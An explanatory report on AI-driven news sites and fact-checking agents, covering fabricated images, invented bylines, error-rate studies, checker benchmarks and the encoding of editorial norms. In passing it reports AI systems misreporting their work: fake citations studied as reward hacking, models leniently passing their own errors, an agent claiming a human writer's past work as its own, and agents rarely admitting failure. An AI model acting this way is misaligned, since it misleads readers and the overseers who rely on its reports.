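Surrey Speak also made up images. Its report on the sentencing of a man for murdering his girlfriend carried an AI-generated portrait of her. Vescera ran the picture through two detection tools and Dimitriadis used a third, and all three attributed it to AI. A member of the woman's family called its use "concerning". The site illustrated a violent robbery in New Westminster with a picture of an elderly woman fighting off a man in a grey hoodie. The robbery did happen, and there is real video of it, but the victim's son said the woman in the picture was not his mother.

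The site's code shows that at least some of its images came from ChatGPT. After Vescera asked about them, the site began labeling some as AI-generated and removed several, including these two.

These images are harder for a text checker to catch than an invented quotation, because the article beside them may be entirely accurate. But the operator's own software, unlike an outside detector, has a record of which images it generated. A simple rule could therefore bar generated pictures from any story about an identifiable victim, without judging whether a picture looks real. Labels alone would still leave a murder victim pictured with a stranger's face, and the operator would have to decide that such pictures are unacceptable before adopting the rule.

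### Invented reporters and copied news

The South Florida Standard's staff were invented. In *The rise and fall of an AI-driven ‘local news outlet’*, Kate Payne (2026) found that the site published three stories a day, seven days a week, and four on Easter Sunday. Its editor-in-chief was "Sofia Delgado", described as a bilingual mother of two from Hialeah. She and her colleagues had AI-generated portraits, biographies full of South Florida clichés, and almost no trace of a career anywhere else. Their few social media accounts dated from early 2026 and contained no posts. The articles were AI rewrites of stories from real news outlets, so much of the news was probably true. The administrators said they had not meant to plagiarise.

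PetaPixel's *These Reporters Working at Local Florida News Website Were Actually AI-Generated* (2026) reports that journalists investigating the site followed its code to Drew Chapin, a former startup chief executive who had pleaded guilty to defrauding investors. Chapin ran 17 similar sites and helped other people with white-collar convictions publish a "counternarrative" about themselves. The site's administrator insists that software generated the reporters' names at random, but even if it did, somebody chose to present those names as a newsroom.

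Brown Brothers Media did the same with its invented authors, and a newer Canadian case shows how easily invented staff can be exposed. The Canadian Press' *Byline or bot?* (2026) reports that attempts to contact We News staff in October returned error messages for every reporter and editor, including "Geneviève Tremblay", a Quebec correspondent who had been filing several stories a day.

Fact-checking might make a site like the South Florida Standard look better than it is. If a checking agent searches the web for each claim in a rewritten article, it will find the article that the site copied and confirm every claim. Requiring two sources doesn't help if the second is another rewrite. To catch the copying, a checker has to compare the article's structure and wording with earlier reports and have a record of where each fact came from. A false byline can be caught only with evidence from outside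 the draft, such as proof that the named person exists and has agreed to the use of their name. In these cases the operator knew that the staff were invented, so only someone else could usefully apply that test.

### False stories that other people repeat

An automated publication can also take in false material from others or spread its own. CitizenWatchReport, a site that NewsGuard lists as an AI content farm, claimed that two US senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine. Russian state media repeated the claim, and from there it spread to large social media accounts in the United States. The claim is doubtful because, at $1,000 a night, the money would pay for 407 nights for each senator.

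Software like World Pulse Now's, which gives more weight to details that recur, could count these copies as confirmation. The useful check is to trace the copies to the first one and see what evidence it gave. Angela Misri, a journalism professor at Toronto Metropolitan University, made a related complaint to Vescera that automated sites treat material from Reuters and Facebook alike.

Models may handle well-known falsehoods better than this suggests. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that when NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots with false stories from Russia, China and Iran, the chatbots mostly debunked them and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. But the software can usually find an existing rebuttal of a known falsehood, and there is none yet for a newly invented one, such as a made-up resignation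 in Vancouver.

Knowledgeable people can also miss fabrications. Ben Werdmuller, a board member of Tiny News Collective, which supports new local newsrooms, wrote *A right-wing media chain tried to replace 47 newspapers with AI* about a plausible but apparently AI-generated report in an outlet called The Editorial. The report claimed that a conservative media entrepreneur had bought 47 weekly newspapers and replaced most of their journalists with AI, and that all 47 closed after readers cancelled and print shops refused the work. After Damon Kiesow alerted him, Werdmuller added a correction saying that the story did not seem to be real, that some of the supposedly closed newsrooms still appeared to exist, and that The Editorial's journalists might not exist.

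Before the correction, Werdmuller had quoted what he called the most important part of the article, about Evelyn Petty, a retired teacher in a town of 1,800 people who printed a weekly newsletter at home and handed it out at the post office. She had 73 subscribers paying $20 a year and lost money on every issue. This is plausible, since her income would be $1,460 a year, or about $28 an issue, and paper and toner could easily cost more than that. A check for internal consistency would therefore have found no problem, nor would a comparison of Werdmuller's post with the article, which he reported faithfully. Someone had to check facts outside the article, such as whether any of the 47 newspapers was still publishing.

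Werdmuller knew the subject well, which may have made him more vulnerable. The story fit what he already believed about local news and careless automation, and it had the small human details that readers associate with a reporter who has been there. An automated publication that used The Editorial as a source would have had no more reason to be suspicious. It might also have missed the correction if it stored the story and never checked it again.

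### How often AI gets the news wrong

The most quoted figures come from the EBU. In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions about the news. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them, and a problem of any size in 81%.

But the 45% includes answers with missing context or poor citations, so it doesn't measure how often answers were false. Sourcing was the most common problem, significant in 31% of answers. Gemini accounted for much of this, with serious sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with at most 24% for any other assistant. The broadcasters had also asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' material where possible, which may have made good sourcing harder. The figures for inaccuracies and quotations are more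 relevant to an automated publication. Significant inaccuracies appeared in 20% of answers, with little difference between the four assistants, and 12% of answers containing direct quotations had serious faults in those quotations.

Results depended heavily on the question. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. Assistants mixed articles from different dates and often gave outdated facts. Copilot named Francis as the current pope in an answer that also gave the date of his death. Much of what a news site publishes is about fast-moving stories, so an average over all questions may understate how often a system that covers breaking news has such problems.

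Assistants were already improving. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later, even though the first round used paid versions of several assistants and the second used free ones. The share of inaccurate answers fell less, from 31% to 25%. The EBU's study has no published follow-up on the same scale, and Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still gives the 2025 figures.

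Suzgun and colleagues' results from February 2026 are the closest thing to an update, and they look far better. On 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day news, four of the six chatbots got more than 90% right, from Claude 4.5 Sonnet at 90.4% to Gemini 3 Flash at 95.6%. GPT-5 scored 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. But the chatbots had five options to choose from, which a system writing an article doesn't have. When the researchers removed the options in a one-day trial, the best systems lost 11 to 13 points, which would put the leader a little under 85%. The questions were about specific details, though, which are probably harder to get right than the average sentence in a news story. All six models have since been superseded, so today's best would very likely do better.

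Most of the errors came from searching. Of 1,497 wrong answers, 38.8% followed a search that found nothing relevant enough, and another 32.7% relied on a related source with different facts. One question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi service had reported 7%, but the chatbot answered 10%, based on an English-language industry site that gave 10% to 12%. When a model found the right source, it almost always took the right answer from it. This suggests that an operator would gain more from better retrieval than from a more careful writer.

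It also means quality will vary by subject. Accuracy on Hindi news averaged 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other five services, because the searches often led to English pages. BBC stories are also easier to find than most. A report on a town council meeting that only one small paper covered may be as hard to find as a Hindi report, and local news is what Surrey Speak and the South Florida Standard claimed to offer.

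Even low error rates add up over an article. If a story makes *n* claims, each true with probability *q*, and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole story is right is *q*ⁿ. With 30 claims at 99% accuracy, that chance is about 74%, so about one story in four contains a mistake. At 95% accuracy, it is about 21%. Real errors tend to cluster because one bad source can spoil several claims, so more stories would be error-free than the formula predicts, but the flawed ones would contain more errors on average.

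### What incident lists miss

None of this evidence shows how often automated publications fabricate material. The studies test chatbots answering questions, and the incidents can't be compared with a known total. For example, nobody knows how many experts News-USA Today quoted in those two months, so the EFF's could be one in ten or one in a thousand.

The incidents are also a biased sample. The EFF noticed the employees invented for it because it has people who watch for its name. Azaroff was running for mayor, and the Bridgeton police could check their own records. If the software had invented a shopper who was unhappy about parking charges, there would be nobody to complain. Harmless inventions like this could be far more common than the scandalous ones and would rarely appear on a list of incidents. Readers would also rarely complain about copied articles whose facts were accurate.

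Chance plays a large part in catching fabrications, even in professional newsrooms. Press Gazette's tracker of AI mishaps in journalism reports that the *Mississippi Free Press* discovered a columnist was fake only when the name on an invoice didn't match. *WIRED* caught another fake freelancer the same way. An automated publication that invents its own staff lacks this check because it receives no invoices from them. Press Gazette asks readers to email cases it has missed, so the tracker is plainly not meant as a count.

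Unrecognised AI text also makes it harder to tell where errors come from. Suzgun and colleagues cite an audit of 1,500 American newspapers which found that AI had written at least part of about 9% of new articles, mostly without disclosure and especially at small local papers. Readers who find a mistake in one of those articles will probably assume a person made it.

For the same reasons, a rise in reported incidents could mean more fabrication, more automated sites, or more reporters looking for fabrications. An automated publication with no reported fabrications may be accurate, or it may have few readers who could spot one.

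## How fact-checking agents test a draft

Readers won't report most invented details, so an automated publication has to find them before it publishes. It usually uses a fact-checking agent, an AI system that splits a draft into claims, looks for evidence on each and returns a verdict. The best agents catch about four in five unsupported claims on a difficult test, but also reject some true ones. Thorough checking also costs more than most content farms would want to pay.

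### The steps of a check

Surrey Speak's report that unionised Amazon workers in Delta had won a raise through collective bargaining makes at least four claims: the workers have a union, the warehouse is in Delta, they got a raise, and bargaining produced it. Only the last is false. A single verdict on the whole sentence would either reject three true claims or miss the error, so the software first splits the draft into separate claims. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) call these atomic facts, short statements that each convey one piece of information. They found that ChatGPT's sentences contained an average of 4.4 atomic facts, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones.

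Splitting can remove context that a claim needs. If the software reduces "the minister denied taking the money" to "the minister took the money", it will check the wrong claim. It also can't check "he resigned on Friday" until it works out who "he" is. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) keeps the pieces but scores the evidence again against the full claim. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) checks whole sentences and fails a sentence if any part of it fails.

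The software then selects which claims to check. It can drop opinions and predictions, which no evidence could settle. Researchers have ranked the rest by public interest or potential harm, but *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) describes what is worth checking as subjective. Ranking claims by legal risk, as RuntimeWire does with whole stories, would put a wrong date near the bottom. An operator who can afford to check every claim doesn't have to choose among them.

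For each remaining claim, the agent writes search queries and retrieves evidence. A query that repeats the claim tends to find pages that repeat it too. "Amazon Delta raise collective bargaining" might well return rewrites of the false story, while "do Amazon workers in Delta have a collective agreement?" could turn up the union's complaint. *ClaimCheck* (2025) summarises the articles it finds and searches again if it needs more evidence.

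Most systems then judge each claim as supported, contradicted or unproven. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) traces this scheme to FEVER, a dataset of claims written from Wikipedia sentences. Evidence supports a claim only if it establishes the claim, rather than merely mentioning the same things. *The Warrant Gap* accepts a passage only if it appears word for word in the evidence and entails the full claim. The post that Hoodline apparently misread would fail that test.

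When a search fails, a fact-checking agent can easily mistake an unproven claim for a false one, though it may only have looked in the wrong place. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an automatic verifier agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample of citations, partly because it couldn't tell nonexistent citations from real ones that its sources didn't cover. The researchers had to add a language model with web access to settle the doubtful cases.

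Finally, the system revises the draft. It can use the evidence to correct a contradicted claim, and it can cut an unproven claim or attribute it to whoever made it. The new sentences also need checking because a language model wrote them. If the draft still fails, the publication gate determines what happens to it.

### Scoring the text and scoring the checker

Min and colleagues built FActScore to grade language models. The score is the precision of a text, the share of its claims that a chosen source supports:

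precision = *S* / (*S* + *N*)

Researchers asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and paid freelancers to check each claim against Wikipedia, at about $4 a biography. Precision, the share of claims that were supported, was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for Perplexity, which could search the web. It was lower for obscure people and towards the end of a biography.

An automated version of the check produced average scores within two percentage points of the human ones. Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out in an average, but a publication needs the right verdict on each claim. ChatGPT judged individual claims more accurately than the other checkers, yet most of its errors were accepting unsupported claims, which is the worse mistake for a news site.

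A text can also score well by leaving things out. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, added a measure for this and replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. It sets a number *K* of facts that a reader would want, and counts how far the text gets towards it:

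recall = min(*S* / *K*, 1)

F1@*K* = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

According to *HalluLens* (2025), Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision in SAFE's tests, at 92.8%, but scored only 73.5 when *K* was 64, compared with 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo. However, this kind of recall only counts facts, so a court report could reach 64 without mentioning the verdict if it included enough details about the building.

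The checker needs scores of its own, and these count flags:

precision = false claims flagged / all claims flagged

recall = false claims flagged / all false claims

Low recall lets errors into print, while low precision means that the system cuts or delays true material.

### The best checkers of 2025 and 2026

Huang and colleagues compared several agents on 621 claims from 15 AI-written research reports, and their own agent, DeepFact-Eval, did best. It reads the whole report to understand what each sentence refers to, then writes a range of queries to find relevant documents. After summarising each document, it goes back to the document with detailed questions about anything the summary left out. If the evidence is still insufficient and there is budget left, it starts another round.

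The older tools do less. SAFE and VeriScore judge claims from the short snippets a search engine returns, and FIRE keeps searching until its confidence is high enough. GPT-Researcher is a general research agent that Huang and colleagues adapted for checking. They counted both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported, and reported precision and recall for supported claims. The catch rates below are calculated from those figures, so they are approximate.

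| Checker | Model | Accuracy | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims wrongly rejected | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | GPT-4.1 | 55.9% | 80% | 59% | Negligible |
| VeriScore | GPT-4.1 | 52.5% | 77% | 63% | Negligible |
| FIRE | GPT-4.1 | 58.5% | 59% | 42% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | GPT-4.1 | 69.1% | 22% | 1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 56% | 11% | $0.21 |
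| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 76% | 12% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-5 | 87.2% | 80% | 8% | Not given |

SAFE caught as many unsupported claims as the best agent, but only because it rejected most of the claims it checked. It tends to call a claim unsupported when its snippets don't contain the evidence. GPT-Researcher, by contrast, accepted nearly any claim that its sources seemed to be about. Its accuracy was much higher than SAFE's, but it would be nearly useless for keeping errors out of a publication.

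Checking ten claims together cuts the cost by four fifths. The catch rate falls from about three quarters to a little over half, though Huang and colleagues call the loss of accuracy minor. For a site that publishes 50 articles a day with 30 claims in each, checking claims one at a time would cost about $1,740 a day, and checking them in groups of ten would cost $315. Both models in the table are now old, and newer ones would very likely be more accurate and cheaper.

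Working alone in their own fields, the PhD-level specialists who labelled the claims got only 60.8% of the hidden test items right. Since 120 of the 143 items contained planted errors, they must have missed at least a quarter of those errors. After three rounds of reviewing evidence that agents had gathered, they reached 90.9%. An operator may therefore lose little accuracy by replacing an unaided human checker with an agent, but would lose much more by removing an editor who reviews the agent's evidence.

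The nearest benchmark to news is AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims that systems check against web pages. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) tested the top two systems from AVeriTeC's 2025 competition. SANCTUARY, the runner-up, got 70.9% of verdicts right on AVeriTeC, and the winner got 60.6%. SANCTUARY placed second because the competition scored evidence as well as verdicts. The rules limited entrants to modest hardware and one minute per claim, so better systems exist. But SANCTUARY's accuracy fell to 37.0% on social media claims about the climate, so an operator should test a checker on the subjects the site covers.

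Most of the difficulty is in finding evidence. When Usmanova and colleagues gave two Llama models the evidence that human annotators had chosen, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points. On the climate claims, both models did about 20 points better with no evidence than with the poor evidence that a simple search found.

The larger Llama model also got 64% of AVeriTeC's verdicts right without seeing any evidence, compared with 70.8% with evidence. It evidently based many verdicts on how plausible the claims sounded or on what it had learned in training, and a checker that works this way will pass a plausible fabrication.

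Written editorial norms seem to help fact-checking agents a little. In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chen, He and Li (2026) turned the news agency AFP's published fact-checking guidelines into instructions an agent can consult while it works. Results improved by 2.2 to 4.8 percentage points over DEFAME, an existing checking agent. This is one of the few direct tests of whether a newsroom's rules can make software work better, and the gain was smaller than the one Usmanova and colleagues got from better evidence.

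### The draft's own sources or the open web

A fact-checking agent can compare the draft with the notes used to write it, or it can search for independent evidence. BestAIweb, a technical site with more than 450 articles, takes the first approach. Its developer explains in *How This Article Was Built (And Why I'm Showing You the Kitchen)* that a research agent gathers facts and links into a fact sheet, a writing agent drafts the article, and a separate agent checks every factual claim against the sheet.

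Checking the draft against the research agent's fact sheet is quick, takes little compute, and is good at catching inventions. If the writing agent makes up an expert, for example, that person won't be on the sheet. But the check misses any errors in the sources, as well as errors the research agent introduced by misreading them. Comparing the draft with the original documents avoids errors of the second kind, but requires processing far more text.

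A checker that searches the web can catch errors that the writing agent copied from a source, such as a false sponsorship. However, the web also contains copies of false stories. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search tools and found that about 16% of the sources the tools cited were AI-generated. Such pages aren't necessarily wrong, but if a checker finds a claim on three of them, all three may have copied it from the same false story. A checker that runs again after publication may also find the site's own article and count it as confirmation.

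Agents are poor at resolving conflicts between sources. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) tested them on an artificial internet in which 43% of the sites had low credibility. The agents had enough information to reach the right answers, but failed because they did not search, compare and combine the evidence well.

An obvious remedy is to restrict the search to trusted outlets, and *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025) uses one of its four agents to find credible evidence. Restricting the search works least well for local news, where a true story may appear only in a small paper or a council document that no list of trusted sources includes.

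The two checks catch different errors, so an operator who can pay for both should probably run the cheap comparison on every claim and search the web for those that would do the most damage if wrong. It is harder to say how well this combination works. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that no current benchmark tests the whole chain from the claim to its citation, the passage cited and the reliability of the source.

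### Quotations

A quotation is easier to check than most claims because the words are either in the source or they aren't. Ordinary software can search a document or transcript for the exact words, without a language model. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) accepts three kinds of match. An exact match is identical character for character. A normalised match ignores capitalisation and small differences in symbols, such as curly and straight quotation marks, which a computer treats as different characters. An elided match allows an ellipsis in the middle. Perplexity's reworded quotation from the Birmingham union leader would fail all three.

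The software also has to check who said the words, so it needs a transcript that names each speaker. If speech recognition made the transcript, it may have written "can" where the speaker said "can't", and a quote that matches the transcript exactly would repeat the mistake. Storing a timestamp for each line lets another program or a person check the audio.

A quotation can match its source word for word and still mislead. If a mayor says "I would never claim that the police chief lied", the excerpt "the police chief lied" passes as an exact quotation. Ellipses make this kind of distortion easier. Catching it requires giving the checker the whole passage and asking whether the excerpt keeps its meaning, which again requires a language model's judgement.

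Zhang and colleagues measured how often genuine quotations support the claims beside them. They had fourteen models answer 222 medical questions from four clinical guidelines and back every claim with a word-for-word quotation. Claude Opus 5 supplied genuine quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but an LLM judge found that the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. GPT-5 mini did best, at 78.3%. Opus 5's claims were mostly sound, since the supported share rose to 85.1% when the researchers searched the same guidelines for better quotations. The model had usually quoted too little. A rule requiring a matching quotation for every claim would therefore be easy to satisfy with quotations that don't fully support the claims.

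### How many errors get through

Suppose a site publishes 50 articles a day, each article makes 30 claims, and 2% of claims are false, independently of one another. Without any check, the share of articles that contain at least one error is

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%

That is about 23 articles a day. If a checker catches 80% of the false claims and the site fixes them, 0.4% of claims are still false, and the share of flawed articles becomes

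1 − 0.996³⁰ ≈ 11%

The site now publishes about six flawed articles a day, or roughly 2,000 a year. Raising the catch rate to 90% would halve the number of errors that get through, and so would halving the number the writing agent makes.

False alarms are the other problem. If the checker wrongly flags 5% of true claims, it raises about 1.5 false alarms per article. Over a day, it flags 24 of the 30 false claims along with 74 of the 1,470 true ones. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is only about 25%, because true claims outnumber false ones by 49 to 1. About 87% of drafts would contain at least one flag, so a site that held all of them would publish only about 13% of its drafts. If the software deleted every flagged claim instead, it would remove about three true claims for each false one.

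These assumptions are close to the best published results. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 also caught about 80% of unsupported claims, but it rejected 8% of supported ones, which would mean 2.4 false alarms per article. Both rates could be quite different on news.

### When the writer and the checker share a blind spot

The example assumes the checker catches 80% of false claims regardless of which model wrote them. This is optimistic if the same model writes and checks the draft, as in the newsroom-style team that Kraishan and colleagues tested. If a model wrongly attributes a union's raise to bargaining, it will probably accept that explanation when it checks the draft.

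*Verification Mirage* (2026) measured this effect with questions about medical images. Six models judged wrong answers from themselves and from one another, without being told which model had written them. After the researchers adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each writer's errors were, each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times higher when the answer was its own. At those ratios, a checker that misses 20% of other models' errors would miss 37% to 68% of its own. In the example above, the site would then publish 10 to 17 flawed articles a day instead of six. Nobody has shown that the effect is this large for news.

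A fact-checking agent may catch more errors if it uses a different model from the one that wrote the draft. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by fresh copies of Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4, the best pair, found 56.7%. But that pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. A small, cheap model from another company did no better than Claude checking itself. These figures are tentative because the study has a single author and incomplete records for the Claude reviews.

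A second checker also helps less than its own catch rate suggests, because models tend to miss the same things. If two checkers miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, the share that both miss is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used this formula to compare 15 models from five families. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, the correlation averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families.

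In the example, two checkers that each miss 20% of false claims would together miss 4% if their errors were independent, and the site would publish about one flawed article a day. At a correlation of 0.36, they would miss 9.8%, and the site would publish nearly three a day. At 0.26, they would miss 8.2%, and it would publish a little over two a day. So the second checker is well worth having, even though it adds its own false alarms. Choosing it from another family prevents only about one flawed article every two days.

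Gorbett and colleagues' measurements agree with this. Pairs from different families accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time and pairs from the same family 9.8%, and with another way of reading the models, the mixed-family pairs did slightly worse. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so accuracy matters more than which company made the model. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors. Adding many more checkers helps little. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 result that a panel of nine leading models provided about as much independent information as two votes.

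Another proposed test doesn't require the operator to know any of the right answers. The operator gives each checker a claim and its opposite, such as "Lima is north of Quito" and "Lima is south of Quito". A checker that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two checkers both accept both claims, they have made the same error, so the rate at which this happens is the minimum rate at which they share errors. The test can't detect a checker that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, and models that have learned to be consistent are more likely to make this mistake.

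### What no search can verify

Original reporting is unproven until someone else confirms it. If a publication is the only one to have read a court file or interviewed a witness, a web search will find nothing to support its account, and a strict checker will flag the most valuable sentence in the story. The evidence has to come from the publication's own records. RuntimeWire could publish hashes of the software files it examined, but nothing similar exists for an in-person conversation.

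Claims from anonymous sources are harder to check. Software can confirm that a quotation matches a recording, but not that the speaker works where they say they do or was in a position to know. In a traditional newsroom, an editor may ask the reporter who the source is and why the source is talking. An agent that received a tip through a web form has never met the source, so a site without reporters may have to refuse anonymous claims.

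Fact-checking agents miss omissions because they start from what the draft contains. An article can accurately report that a teacher faced an assault charge but leave out the acquittal. A separate search for later developments might find the acquittal, but the agents in Chien and colleagues' newswriting test were weak at this kind of search.

*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested models on newsroom-style questions about documents and found that they seldom invented facts and more often added interpretations the documents didn't support. A careful checker can catch some of these, such as an opinion presented without its attribution. It can do less about framing, which is a matter of choice and emphasis. If a reporter asks a police chief about resigning and the chief declines to discuss it, the transcript supports every word of the headline "Police chief refuses to rule out resigning", even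 if nobody else had suggested a resignation.

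## Turning editorial norms into rules, and deciding what gets published

Most editors would reject the headline about the police chief because they would recognise it as unfair, though few newsrooms have a written rule against it. The operator of an automated publication has to turn that judgement into a rule software can apply, and then decide what happens to a draft that fails.

### Four ways to encode a norm

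One editorial norm is that anyone accused in a story should get a chance to respond. An operator can write this norm into a rulebook, teach it through examples, have an LLM judge score drafts against it, or write a program that blocks any draft that breaks it.

A rulebook is a set of editorial norms written as instructions for the AI. For example, a rule might read, "Ask anyone accused of wrongdoing for comment, and report their answer." Such rules are quick to write and change, and a person can read them and disagree with them. At RunAgentRun, the expensive supervising model wrote the rulebook before the cheaper model drafted any daily stories. The rulebook describes the intended readers, such as a sole trader or a team leader, and what interests them, such as saving money. However, the model may not follow the rulebook, and adding more rules can make this worse.

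To teach by example, the operator gives the model past stories that handled accusations well. The model can pick up habits that nobody wrote down, such as how much space a denial usually gets. It can also pick up bad habits. If the old stories always put the denial in the last paragraph, the new ones probably will too.

An LLM judge reads the finished draft and scores it for fairness. It can assess things a keyword search can't, such as whether the story reasonably summarizes the accused person's reply. But its scores can vary between runs, and if it is given only the draft, it can't check whether anyone contacted that person.

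A program can check that. It might block the draft unless the email log shows a message to the accused and either a reply or a wait of 24 hours. It applies the rule the same way every time, however persuasive the draft is. But determining whether the story accuses somebody usually takes a language model, and the program can't distinguish a sincere question from a loaded one.

### What an archive can teach

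Platformer's *How much of my boss's job can AI do?* describes how a reporter at the technology newsletter used Claude Fable 5 in 2026 to build an agent that imitated the editor, Casey Newton. The reporter collected nearly six years of posts, every edit Newton had made to the reporter's articles in Google Docs, and almost a year of the team's private chat. Claude turned this archive into a detailed style guide, including Newton's average paragraph length and how he refers to his colleagues.

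The agent's first column was about layoffs at Microsoft and focused on the wording of the company's statement. The reporter had Claude compare it with real Platformer columns. Claude concluded that Newton asks "who made this decision, who pays for it", and added instructions to find the strongest real person who would dispute a column's verdict and to present that person's argument at its best. The agent's arguments then became more concrete. The reporter describes the changes as slightly more complicated versions of "be more concrete!!", but the instruction about a real opponent gives the model a specific task that a reader can check.

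Newton accepted the finished agent's first pitch. The agent broke down partway through the story, as the reporter's earlier agent had six months before. With some help, it produced a column about the White House's voluntary AI safety framework, and the reporter thought the column was pretty good.

It made about one factual error every two columns, which the reporter considered not much worse than a human writer's rate. If a column contains 30 checkable claims, that is one error in 60, or 1.7%, close to the 2% assumed for the example site in the previous section. A larger archive probably wouldn't reduce these errors much, because a model can learn how Newton argues from old columns but can't get this week's facts from them.

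The agent also learned from the archive to write as Newton. In its column on the White House, it refers to what "I wrote" three months earlier, which Newton may have written but the agent can't have. An operator who builds a style guide from a real writer's work therefore needs a separate rule about bylines and the first person.

The agent did worse as an editor. It had learned from past edits that Platformer pieces should have punchy openings and use quotations and sources clearly and charitably. But about 70% of its comments were unhelpful, while the reporter found about 95% of the real Newton's comments helpful. It once objected to calling an angry post by the investor David Sacks a "dunk". The reporter still thought the useful 30% worth having because the comments came so quickly.

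That works only if someone can ignore the other 70%. In an automated newsroom, a writing agent would receive the comments, and if it followed them all, more than two thirds of its changes would be pointless or harmful. The percentages are one person's estimates, and that person may have dismissed some valid criticism, but the gap between 95% and 30% is too wide for that to be the only explanation.

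### Which norms software can apply

Some norms are much easier to encode than others. The list below ranks them from easiest to hardest, based on individual cases rather than a controlled comparison.

| Norm | Most suitable encoding | How well it works |
|---|---|---|
| House style | Rulebook and examples, with code for spellings and lengths | Well, and mistakes rarely do harm |
| Links to sources | Code that blocks a draft if a link is missing | Well for whether a link exists, but not for whether the page supports the claim |
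| Exact quotations | Code that searches the source for the words | Well for the wording, but not for the context |
| Newsworthiness | Rulebook, with examples of accepted and rejected stories | Partly |
| Fairness | Rulebook and LLM judge, with code to enforce a wait for replies | Poorly, because a hostile story can meet every formal requirement |
| Independence | Disclosure that outsiders can check | Hardly at all from inside the system |

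House style is easy to check because everything needed is on the page. For example, a program or a judge can check whether a headline is too long without any outside knowledge.

Newsworthiness depends on who the readers are, what they already know and what else happened that day. At RuntimeWire, Merket tuned the assignment editor more than any other agent, yet about half the stories still begin with something he noticed. An archive of published work is incomplete training data for this judgement because it leaves out the stories that editors turned down. A site like RuntimeWire has plenty of rejected candidates in its database, but the software rejected most of them. A model trained on those decisions would learn to repeat the software's judgement, so a person would first have to review a sample and mark the mistakes.

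Fairness and independence are hardest because little of either shows in a draft, and the operator may have a reason to break them.

### What newsrooms say about built-in controls

Traditional newsrooms are also trying to put norms into software, partly because their editors can't keep up with reviewing AI output. Ramaa Sharma interviewed 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics in 13 countries for the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*. Some newsrooms had no formal policy on AI. Others had a set of written principles, a committee and a requirement that a person check the output. A few large broadcasters, including the BBC and Czech Television, had appointed staff to oversee AI. Nearly all still regarded human review as their main safeguard.

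Sannuta Raghu, who heads AI products at the Indian news site Scroll, told Sharma that editors get fatigued from going through AI text "with this fine-tooth comb". Scroll has therefore limited how much AI-assisted output its staff have to review. Veronika Macurova Krizova of Czech Television noted that it is easy to skip opening the passages an AI tool cites. In experiments with 1,372 participants, Shaw and Nave of the Wharton business school found that people adopted AI answers the researchers had deliberately made wrong. So an operator can't assume that a human approval step will catch what the software misses, especially if the reviewer sees hundreds of drafts and most are fine.

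Raghu's alternative is the News Atom, a format that labels each sentence of a news story with its origin, attribution and editorial context. If a label marks a sentence as an allegation from a police statement, a program could block any summary that repeats the allegation without mentioning the police. The IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, is exploring whether the format could become a standard. The format would help only if the labels were right, and in an automated publication a model would have to write them.

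Other controls limit which sources the software can use. Factchequeado, a fact-checking organisation for Spanish speakers in the United States, restricts its chatbot to selected official sources and its own journalism. It negotiated regular automated testing with the supplier and runs its own evaluations every two weeks.

Some norms can't be written as rules about a single draft. James Fletcher, who leads the BBC's work on responsible AI, gives the example of a translation tool that uses male pronouns too often, which is visible across 10,000 translations but not in one. Fairness between political parties or neighbourhoods is similar, because each story may be defensible while the coverage as a whole is lopsided. Only sampling stories after publication could detect that imbalance.

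Fletcher also wants AI decisions to work like other editorial decisions at the BBC, which thousands of staff make on their own, consulting a central team when they need support. This relies on people knowing when they need help, but the agents that Kraishan and colleagues tested rarely reported that they had failed.

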